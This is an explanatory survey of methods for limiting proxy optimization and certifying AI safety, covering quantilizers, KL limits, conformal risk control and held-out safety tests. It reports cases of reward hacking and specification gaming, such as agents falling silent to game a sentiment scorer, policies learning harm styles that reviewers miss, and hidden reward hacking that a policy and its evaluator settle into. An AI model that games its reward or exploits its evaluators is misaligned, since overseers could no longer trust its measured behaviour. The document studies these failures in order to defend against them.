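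Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed quantilization, a limit that doesn't depend on how wrong the proxy is. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the method. A quantilizer starts with a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a person might choose. It ranks the actions by the proxy and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

Sampling from the top fraction q of a trusted distribution, as ranked by the proxy, makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was before. If costs are never negative, the expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times what it was. For the top 1%, that limit is 100 times, even if the proxy ranks the most harmful actions highest. Best-of-100 selection also makes no output more than 100 times as likely, so it has the same guarantee.

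A 1% quantilizer has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats and a chi-squared divergence of 99. Other policies with the same divergence can concentrate on a single rare output much more strongly:

| Limit | Highest probability for a one-in-a-million output |
|---|---|
| KL divergence of 4.6 nats | 38% |
| Chi-squared divergence of 99 | 1% |
| 1% quantilizer | 0.01% |

The developer needs to know that the trusted distribution's expected harm would still be tolerable if multiplied by 1/q. When q is 1%, a one-in-a-million chance of disaster becomes at most one in 10,000, but a 1% chance could become a certainty. The guarantee also weakens over repeated choices, because picking each of six actions from the top 10% can make a particular sequence a million times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution.

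*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that when the developer knows only the proxy's average error, a quantilizer's guarantee also depends on the direction of the errors. If the proxy never underestimates true reward, and overestimates it by at most k on average under the trusted distribution, a quantilizer's average true reward is at least its average proxy reward minus k/q. No other strategy has a better guarantee. But if the proxy also greatly underestimates some actions, those errors can offset large overestimates in the average, and the quantilizer may select only the overestimated actions. If neither kind of error is limited, only imitating the trusted distribution has a guarantee.

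In Carey's experiments with two control tasks and a pinball game, policies trained to maximize the proxy exploited it, and quantilizers did better. Compared with plain imitation of human players, a 1% quantilizer did clearly better in one control task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other and in pinball, the only one of the three where the guarantee applied. The guarantee assumes that the system samples exactly from the top fraction, but Carey's networks had to learn to do this from examples, and the top 1% of the 380 recorded pinball games would be only about four games.

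*Embedded Agency* (2019) objects that lowering q seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until the system fails, possibly without warning. It also argues that a quantilizer has no particular reason to make the systems it builds quantilizers. According to MIRI, a quantilizer can avoid handing its decisions to a maximizer if doing so would be bizarre under the trusted distribution. However, a quantilizer can still make a rare action 1/q times as likely as it is under that distribution.

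### Low training error and high regret

Limits on distance would matter less if developers could make the reward model accurate enough. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, by Lukas Fluri, summarizes a joint paper on whether low average error on the training data guarantees a good policy. The paper measures a policy by its regret, which is how far it falls short of the best policy. It calls a data distribution safe if every reward model with low enough error on it leads to a policy with low regret.

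If the data include every possible action, even rarely, a low enough error is always safe. But how low it must be depends on how often the rarest action appears in the data, so it may be unattainable for a chatbot with a vast number of possible answers. For any fixed level of error, data with too few examples of some bad policy's behaviour are unsafe.

Fluri's example is a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. Harmful answers can come in many styles, including one that replaces every space with a cat emoji. If that style is almost absent from the data, a reward model can score harmful answers written in it highly with almost no effect on average error, and the policy can learn to use it. More varied data may not be enough, because if there are 1,000 such styles, at least one makes up no more than 0.1% of the data.

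The paper proves a similar result for RLHF with a KL penalty, provided the reference policy makes some bad answer unlikely enough. The KL divergence needed to make an answer likely grows only with the logarithm of its rarity, while the possible error grows in direct proportion to its rarity. Suppose the average error may be at most 0.001. An answer with a probability of one in a million can then be overrated by 1,000, while making it nearly certain takes 13.8 nats of KL divergence. At one in a billion, the possible error is a million, but the KL divergence is only 20.7 nats.

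Limiting the range of scores would prevent this. If the highest and lowest scores differ by at most B, the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β makes no answer more than e^(B/β) times as likely as the reference does. This bound resembles a quantilizer's guarantee, but this bound holds only if training finds the best policy exactly.

These worst-case results show that a bad reward model can pass the accuracy test, but not that ordinary training is likely to produce one. Fluri notes that deep learning often does better than its worst case and calls the results "weak evidence" that current methods aren't ready for high-stakes uses.

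### When the reference is a learned imitation

The reference for a language model is usually a model trained to predict what people would write. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that staying close to such an imitation may not keep a policy close to the people it imitates. Suppose people never take some action, but the imitation gives it a probability of 1%. A policy that matches the imitation exactly then has zero KL divergence from it but infinite KL divergence from the people.

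A careful imitator has to assign some probability to such actions in unfamiliar situations because what people would do there is uncertain. Cohen and colleagues consider an ideal imitator that uses every computable explanation of people's behaviour and gives short ones more weight. For each explanation, there is a variant that agrees with it until some new event occurs, then switches to maximizing reward. As in Cohen and Hutter's proof, data from before the event can't count against this variant.

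If the switch takes 20 extra bits to describe, the variant starts with about a millionth of the original explanation's weight. A policy that follows the variant after the event has a total KL divergence of at most about 14 nats, however long it continues. More training data hardly helps, because simple events that have never happened before remain possible. The result applies even if the people being imitated would never behave this way.

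To see whether something similar happens in practice, the researchers trained an agent to play a teacher in a conversation. The language model Mixtral played the student and also served as the reference. The reward was another model's score of how positive the student's replies sounded. The agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for a 256-token conversation.

The agents learned to say nothing. If the student also said nothing, the scoring model counted the empty reply as neutral and gave half the maximum reward. With a budget of 20 nats, an agent could use most of it on a few silent turns at the start. The reference then predicted more silence, so staying silent used almost none of the remaining budget. With 10 nats, the strategy worked less reliably. GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred the original model's teaching to the 20-nat agents' in 89% of comparisons and to the 10-nat agents' in 85%.

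A budget of 10 nats roughly allows behaviour that the reference would show once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers fall silent even that often, so the agents probably diverged more from human behaviour than from the reference that imitates it. In longer conversations with the same total budget, silence was at least as common, even though the average KL divergence per token was lower. They therefore recommend limiting the total for a conversation, not the average per token. Silence is a mild failure, and the experiment doesn't test the claim that reward-maximizing policies are simple, which the more alarming part of the theory depends on.

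They propose a pessimistic imitator as a remedy. It keeps a set of plausible explanations of people's behavior, chosen by the same rule as in Bengio and colleagues' third bound on harm, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them predicts. If the true explanation is in the set, the imitator's probability for an action is never higher than the probability that people take it. Any policy within a given KL divergence of the imitator is then at least as close to people's own policy. The imitator also gives zero probability to any action people would never take, so no policy with a finite KL divergence from the imitator can take that action.

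When the explanations disagree, these lowest probabilities add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a person for help. As with Cohen and Hutter's agent, these requests provably become rare over time. But nobody has found a practical way to compute this imitator. An ensemble of models might approximate it, but the researchers hesitate to rely on one where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that its models cover all the important explanations.

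## Testing the bound on the outputs that optimization produces

A limit on distance from a reference protects a system only if the proxy's errors near the reference are as small as the developer assumes. A more direct approach is to let the optimizer finish, then measure the true safety of a sample of its outputs. Even if the optimizer searched a million candidates to find each output, this doesn't bias the measurement, because the sample is drawn from the outputs the optimizer selected.

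### Selected-risk calibration

Thind and colleagues showed that a margin can cover 90% of random inputs and still fail at most of the decisions a solver returns. They calibrate on the returned decisions instead. Each data point is a task, which consists of a randomly drawn objective and the decision the solver returns for it. The selected risk is the probability that this decision violates the true limit.

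The procedure uses a separate set of objectives for each step:

1. The developer proposes margins of several shapes, from a constant to one that grows with the proxy's estimated local error. The developer then adjusts their sizes until they all worsen the objective by the same amount on average.
2. The solver runs with each margin on a second set of objectives, and a simulator counts the true violations. The developer keeps the margin with the fewest and makes no further changes.
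3. The solver runs with the locked margin on a third set. If there are few enough violations, the developer certifies the margin. Otherwise the procedure abstains.

The winner's count in the second step is probably too low because of the optimizer's curse. The third step doesn't have this bias, since the developer locked the margin before using those objectives.

In the main study, the target was a selected risk of at most 12%, and the third set had 300 objectives. A margin with a true risk of exactly 12% would produce 36 violations on average. If the developer tested one margin and accepted a 5% chance of certifying it wrongly, the margin could pass with up to 26 violations. Thind and colleagues tested 40 margins, so they divided the 5% by 40, which lowers the limit to 19 violations. This keeps the chance of wrongly certifying any of the 40 margins to at most 5%.

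They checked 30 of the margins on another 200 objectives each. The 22 certified margins had violation rates of at most 5%, and the eight rejected margins had rates between 13% and 20%. When they repeated the certification with new objectives, 39 of the 40 decisions were the same. The test would have been less reliable for rates between 5% and 12%, but none of the 30 measured rates fell in that range. For example, a margin with a true risk of 8% meets the target but would pass only about one time in six.

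Certification also takes many simulator runs. At one setting it took 1,800, of which 1,500 were used to compare five shapes on 300 objectives and 300 to certify the winner. A developer could have used those runs to improve the proxy.

The test can reject a bad margin but can't improve it. In a separate experiment, Thind and colleagues therefore fitted a correction to the proxy's errors on the decisions the optimizer returned. They compared it with other methods that worsened the objective by the same amount. The table gives the share of decisions that violated the true limit when the objective was allowed to worsen by the largest of three amounts.

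| Method | Methane reactor | Williams–Otto plant | Hanoi water network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction fitted at returned decisions | 7% | 8% | 10% |
| C-MICL | 33% | 34% | 44% |
| C-MICL retrained on the same extra data | 12% | 23% | 43% |
| Constant margin | 26% | 20% | 22% |
| Locally weighted margin | 38% | 21% | 8% |

The retrained version of C-MICL shows that part of the gain came from the extra data, at least in the first two problems. On the water network, where the proxy was already very accurate, a simpler method did slightly better. With a quarter of the budget, even the fitted correction left violation rates of 18% to 42%, so a developer with a 12% target could not have deployed any of the results.

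### How far a safe policy's data let a new policy go

Thind and colleagues could test unsafe decisions harmlessly in a simulator. When testing could hurt someone, a developer may have only records from an older policy that is known to be safe. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) use these records to decide how far a new policy may depart from the old one.

They mix the two policies by giving each action a probability proportional to:

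min(π_new, β·π_safe)

With a small β, the mixture reproduces the safe policy, and with a large β, it reproduces the new policy. The developer knows how often each mixture would take each action, so they can estimate its harm just by reweighting the safe policy's records. The method also adds one imaginary record with the worst possible loss and the largest possible weight, to allow for harm missing from the records.

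Suppose the safe policy gives risky answers 1% of the time, the new policy gives them 50% of the time, and half of all risky answers cause harm. The developer has 1,000 records, including ten risky answers, five of them harmful.

| β | Risky answers | True harm rate | Estimate with the imaginary record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| 4.5 | 8.3% | 4.1% | 4.9% |
| 5 | 9.1% | 4.5% | 5.4% |
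| 50 | 50% | 25% | 28.6% |

With a limit of 5%, the method would accept β = 4.5 and reject β = 5, although both are safe. It raises β from its lowest value and stops before the first estimate over the limit, so it can't go on to choose a higher β that looks safe by chance.

Reweighting works here, unlike for a solver that lands exactly on a limit, because Prinster and colleagues require that the safe policy can take every action the new policy can. They prove that the expected loss is at most α + max(α, B − α)·ε, where α is the limit, B is the largest possible loss, and ε measures the relative change in the chosen β when one record is replaced. With α = 0.05, B = 1 and ε = 0.02, instability in the choice of β raises the bound from 0.05 to 0.069.

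The guarantee also applies to the average over possible sets of records. A method would still average 5% harm if it produced a harmless policy from half of them and a policy with 10% harm from the rest. The proof assumes exact weights, which are infeasible to compute after many policy updates, so the experiments approximate them.

In one experiment, a learning system chose which data points to label next, and some choices broke a constraint. The method kept violations at its 20% limit on all three datasets while prediction error fell. In another experiment, a small language model proposed sequences in an artificial version of molecule design. Without a limit, over 80% of its proposals became infeasible. Limits somewhat above 60% gave slightly better final designs than no limit, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. A limit that loose is useful for efficiency but wouldn't be acceptable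 if violations caused serious harm.

*High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (Guo, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) replaces the guarantee about an average with one about the chosen policy. Its margin covers the largest underestimate of risk among all the candidate policies, so any candidate that passes is safe with a stated probability. The method estimates this margin by repeatedly applying random weights to the records' contributions and recording the largest error. If no candidate passes, the system uses the safe policy. The guarantee holds only as the amount of data approaches infinity, and only for a fixed, finite list of candidates. The method had the lowest risk of those compared on the three main tasks, which included breast cancer diagnosis and answering safety questions.

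### Recalibrating after each update

Once a new policy is in use, the developer can recalibrate on the data it produces, but each margin still comes from the previous policy's behaviour. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) measures the effect on a fixed model of a robot's movements. A margin with 90.2% coverage under the original conditions covered 81.6%, 69.0% and 55.0% of cases as the conditions shifted further. Reweighting the old data restored coverage to between 90% and 92%, and the average margin was only about 8% wider even at the largest shift. The experiment used a controlled shift that stayed within the range of the old data.

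Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, instead widen the margin by the most that the next update could change. In their example, a car keeps a distance r from a pedestrian's predicted path, and the pedestrian reacts to the car. Measurements under the current policy show that a distance q would be enough. Changing r changes the car's route, which can change the pedestrian's. If each metre of change in r can move the pedestrian by at most κ metres, the next distance r′ must satisfy:

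r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|

When q is smaller than r, the smallest solution is (q + κr)/(1 + κ). In a simulation with small drones, r started at 8 metres, q was about 1.31 and κ was 0.6, so the next distance was (1.31 + 4.8)/1.6 = 3.82 metres. The distance had fallen to about 1 metre by the fifth update.

A naive method would move straight to 1.31 metres. In the car simulation, the naive method's coverage fell almost to zero in the early rounds and recovered only once the policy stopped changing much. In the drone simulation it caused no collisions, because the other drones had learned to avoid them. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) adds a similar allowance when it updates robot controllers.

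The distance provably converges if κ is below one third and some technical conditions hold. The drone simulation also converged, which is encouraging, but it used a κ of 0.6, so the theorem doesn't explain that result. A comparable limit on how much an update can change a language model's answers would be hard to establish.

### Held-out safety tests

A developer can also treat the whole training process as something that might fail and test its final product. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, call an algorithm Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, if it satisfies:

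Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Here D is the data, a(D) is the policy the algorithm returns, and g measures undesirable behaviour, where positive values are unacceptable. The usual design splits the data in two. The algorithm trains a candidate policy on one part and uses the other to calculate an upper confidence bound on the candidate's g. If the bound is above zero, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a policy.

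Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on simulated insulin treatment for type 1 diabetes. A standard algorithm often returned policies that made dangerously low blood sugar more common, even though its reward function penalized low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it could improve on the original treatment with three to six months of data. The user still has to define the undesirable behaviour, so the test can't detect harms nobody thought of.

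Chittepu and colleagues apply this design to language models. They train against a stricter limit than the test uses, because a candidate that barely meets the test's limit in training may fail the test. In training, the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation must be within the limit, and they deliberately make the multiple larger than the test requires. The allowance in the test itself can be small. For example, it is about 0.1 with 4,000 test prompts, costs with a standard deviation of 5, and 90% confidence.

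They compared their method with Safe RLHF at five cost limits, with one run at each. Both methods met limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only theirs met −9 and −12. None of their 30 repeated trials failed, which puts the failure rate below 9.5% with 95% confidence, barely under the 10% they allowed. Every candidate passed the test, so the trials support the cautious training but don't show whether the test would reject an unsafe model.

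### Why retrying until a model passes destroys the guarantee

When a model fails its safety test, a developer will usually change something and try again, so each attempt works like another candidate in an optimizer's search. If every model is unsafe and has a 5% chance of passing a fresh test, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts passes is 64%. The final report would still show a model that passed a test whose error rate is 5%.

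The correction for a fixed number of candidates works here too, so with 20 planned attempts each test may have an error rate of 0.25%. If the number of attempts is unknown, the test on attempt t can have an error rate of 5%/(t(t + 1)), which is 2.5% for the first, 0.83% for the second and 0.012% for the twentieth. These rates never add up to more than 5%, however many attempts are made.

Reusing test data is worse, because a developer can fit later models to the earlier results. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and a developer submits 500 sets of random guesses and sees each score. The developer reverses the answers in every set that scored below 50%, then takes a majority vote of all 500 sets. The vote will score about 71% on the test but 50% on new questions. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, explains that the possible error grows exponentially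 faster with the number of adaptive tests than with the number of tests chosen in advance. When there are as many adaptive tests as examples, the guarantee no longer gives a useful limit on the error.

Revealing less about each test result slows overfitting to the held-out data. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes a mechanism that reveals nothing beyond a confirmation when a result agrees with the held-out data. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) reveals only whether a hypothesis passed.

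Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, work out how to divide the error budget in this case. They study a system that proposes K changes to itself in each round and accepts a change only if a fixed test set shows an improvement. The system learns which change won, if any, but sees no scores. Its proposals can therefore depend on the test set only through the history of decisions. With p acceptances in the first t − 1 rounds, there are C(t − 1, p)·K^p possible histories, where C(t − 1, p) counts the ways to choose the p rounds. Each comparison in round t receives an error budget of:

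α / [t(t + 1) · (p + 1)(p + 2) · C(t − 1, p) · K^(p+1)]

With α = 5% and K = 8, each comparison in the first round has an error budget of 0.16%. In the tenth round, after two acceptances, each has a budget of about two in a billion. The evidence required grows far more slowly than the budget shrinks, because it depends on the budget's logarithm. If the test set has 10,000 tasks and the two versions differ on 10% of them, the smallest improvement the test can reliably detect rises from about 1.2 percentage points in the first round to 2.0 in the tenth.

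Sun and colleagues let a language model spend 200 rounds improving a program that classifies forest cover. Their method of accepting changes let through only real improvements, while up to 20.7% of the changes accepted by other methods were not. Final accuracy with their method was within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternative. The same method would work for a safety limit, but it would fail as soon as the developers read the test cases that a model got wrong and used them to fix the next version.

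### Refreshing the proxy during training

Developers more often use new checks to repair the proxy than to certify the policy. They collect outputs from the current policy, label them, retrain the proxy and resume optimizing the policy, as in Safe RLHF's three rounds of relabelling. The new labels come from the region that optimization has reached, but the next round of training moves the policy again.

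In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested whether this process converges. They trained a 410-million-parameter policy for four rounds. In each round, they used a seven-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labellers to label pairs of new answers to 1,000 instructions, and trained a much smaller proxy reward model on the labels. The gap between proxy and true reward generally shrank from round to round. For most methods, the gains diminished after three rounds, and a small amount of over-optimization remained after the fourth.

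Training each reward model on the labels from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest labels or a sample. Restarting the policy from the original model in every round was the most robust choice. Policies that continued from an earlier round often failed to recover from early over-optimization.

These results suggest that relabelling can converge, at least for small models over a few rounds. But the large reward model defined the true reward, so its labels could not be wrong. Human labellers can overlook the same kind of harm in every round, and the proxy would then never learn to detect it.

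Other methods adapt continuously. *CoRe* (2026) finds that a video generator exploited a fixed reward model, and proposes refitting the reward model to the generator's current samples throughout training. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a second language model reads the answers that training is reinforcing, describes any new form of reward hacking, and adds it to a list that a judge penalizes. This approach assumes that new exploits will keep appearing, and can penalize only those the second model notices. The survey by Wang and colleagues warns that a policy and its evaluator can settle into a new, hidden form of reward hacking if they only adapt to each other. It adds that rewards the system generates for itself often can't replace outside human preferences.

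A refreshed proxy may be much better than a fixed one, but refreshing it doesn't guarantee anything about the final policy. For a guarantee, the developer needs labels on the final policy's outputs that weren't used in training or to repair the proxy, because labels used that way no longer provide an independent test.

### New tasks, rare harms and costs that are hard to check

A certificate applies to one optimizer and one distribution of tasks. Thind and colleagues point out that another solver, or the same solver with a different number of starting points, may return different decisions and would need a new certificate. Their objectives came in equal numbers from five families, so an overall violation rate of 5% could mean 25% in one family and none in the other four. For chatbots, Chittepu and colleagues assume that users' prompts stay similar to those in the test, but people who want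 harmful answers will look for new ways to ask.

Showing that harm is rare requires a very large sample. If a policy causes harm with probability p, the chance of seeing no harm in n independent outputs is (1 − p)^n. To show with 95% confidence that p is below one in 1,000, a developer needs about 3,000 outputs, none of them harmful. For one in a million, the number is about three million. If the test is one of 20 attempts, these numbers double. A developer might pay people to examine a few tens of thousands of outputs, which could certify that the rate is below about one in 10,000. That would still allow up to 100 harmful outputs in every million.

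The test also depends on reviewers recognizing harmful outputs. If they miss a fifth of them, a certified rate of 12% could really be 15%. If that fifth was estimated from ordinary outputs, reviewers may miss even more of the optimized policy's harmful outputs, because a policy trained on similar judgments may have learned to produce the kinds of harm that reviewers overlook.

Some harms can't be observed even afterward. A medicine harms a patient who would have done better without it, but nobody sees both outcomes for the same person. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) shows that a developer can still limit the harm rate by using a cautious label. If outcomes are either good or bad, harm requires a bad outcome with treatment and a good one without it. In a randomized trial, a treated patient who did well was therefore not harmed, and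 an untreated patient who did badly would not have been harmed by treatment.

Their method calibrates on observable labels instead of the unobservable harm, and treats a new patient only if the evidence against harm is strong enough. With data from a randomized trial, this keeps the probability of harming a new patient below a chosen limit without assuming that any model of the outcomes is correct. Some patients who would have benefited go untreated, because the method has to allow for harms that the trial data can't rule out.
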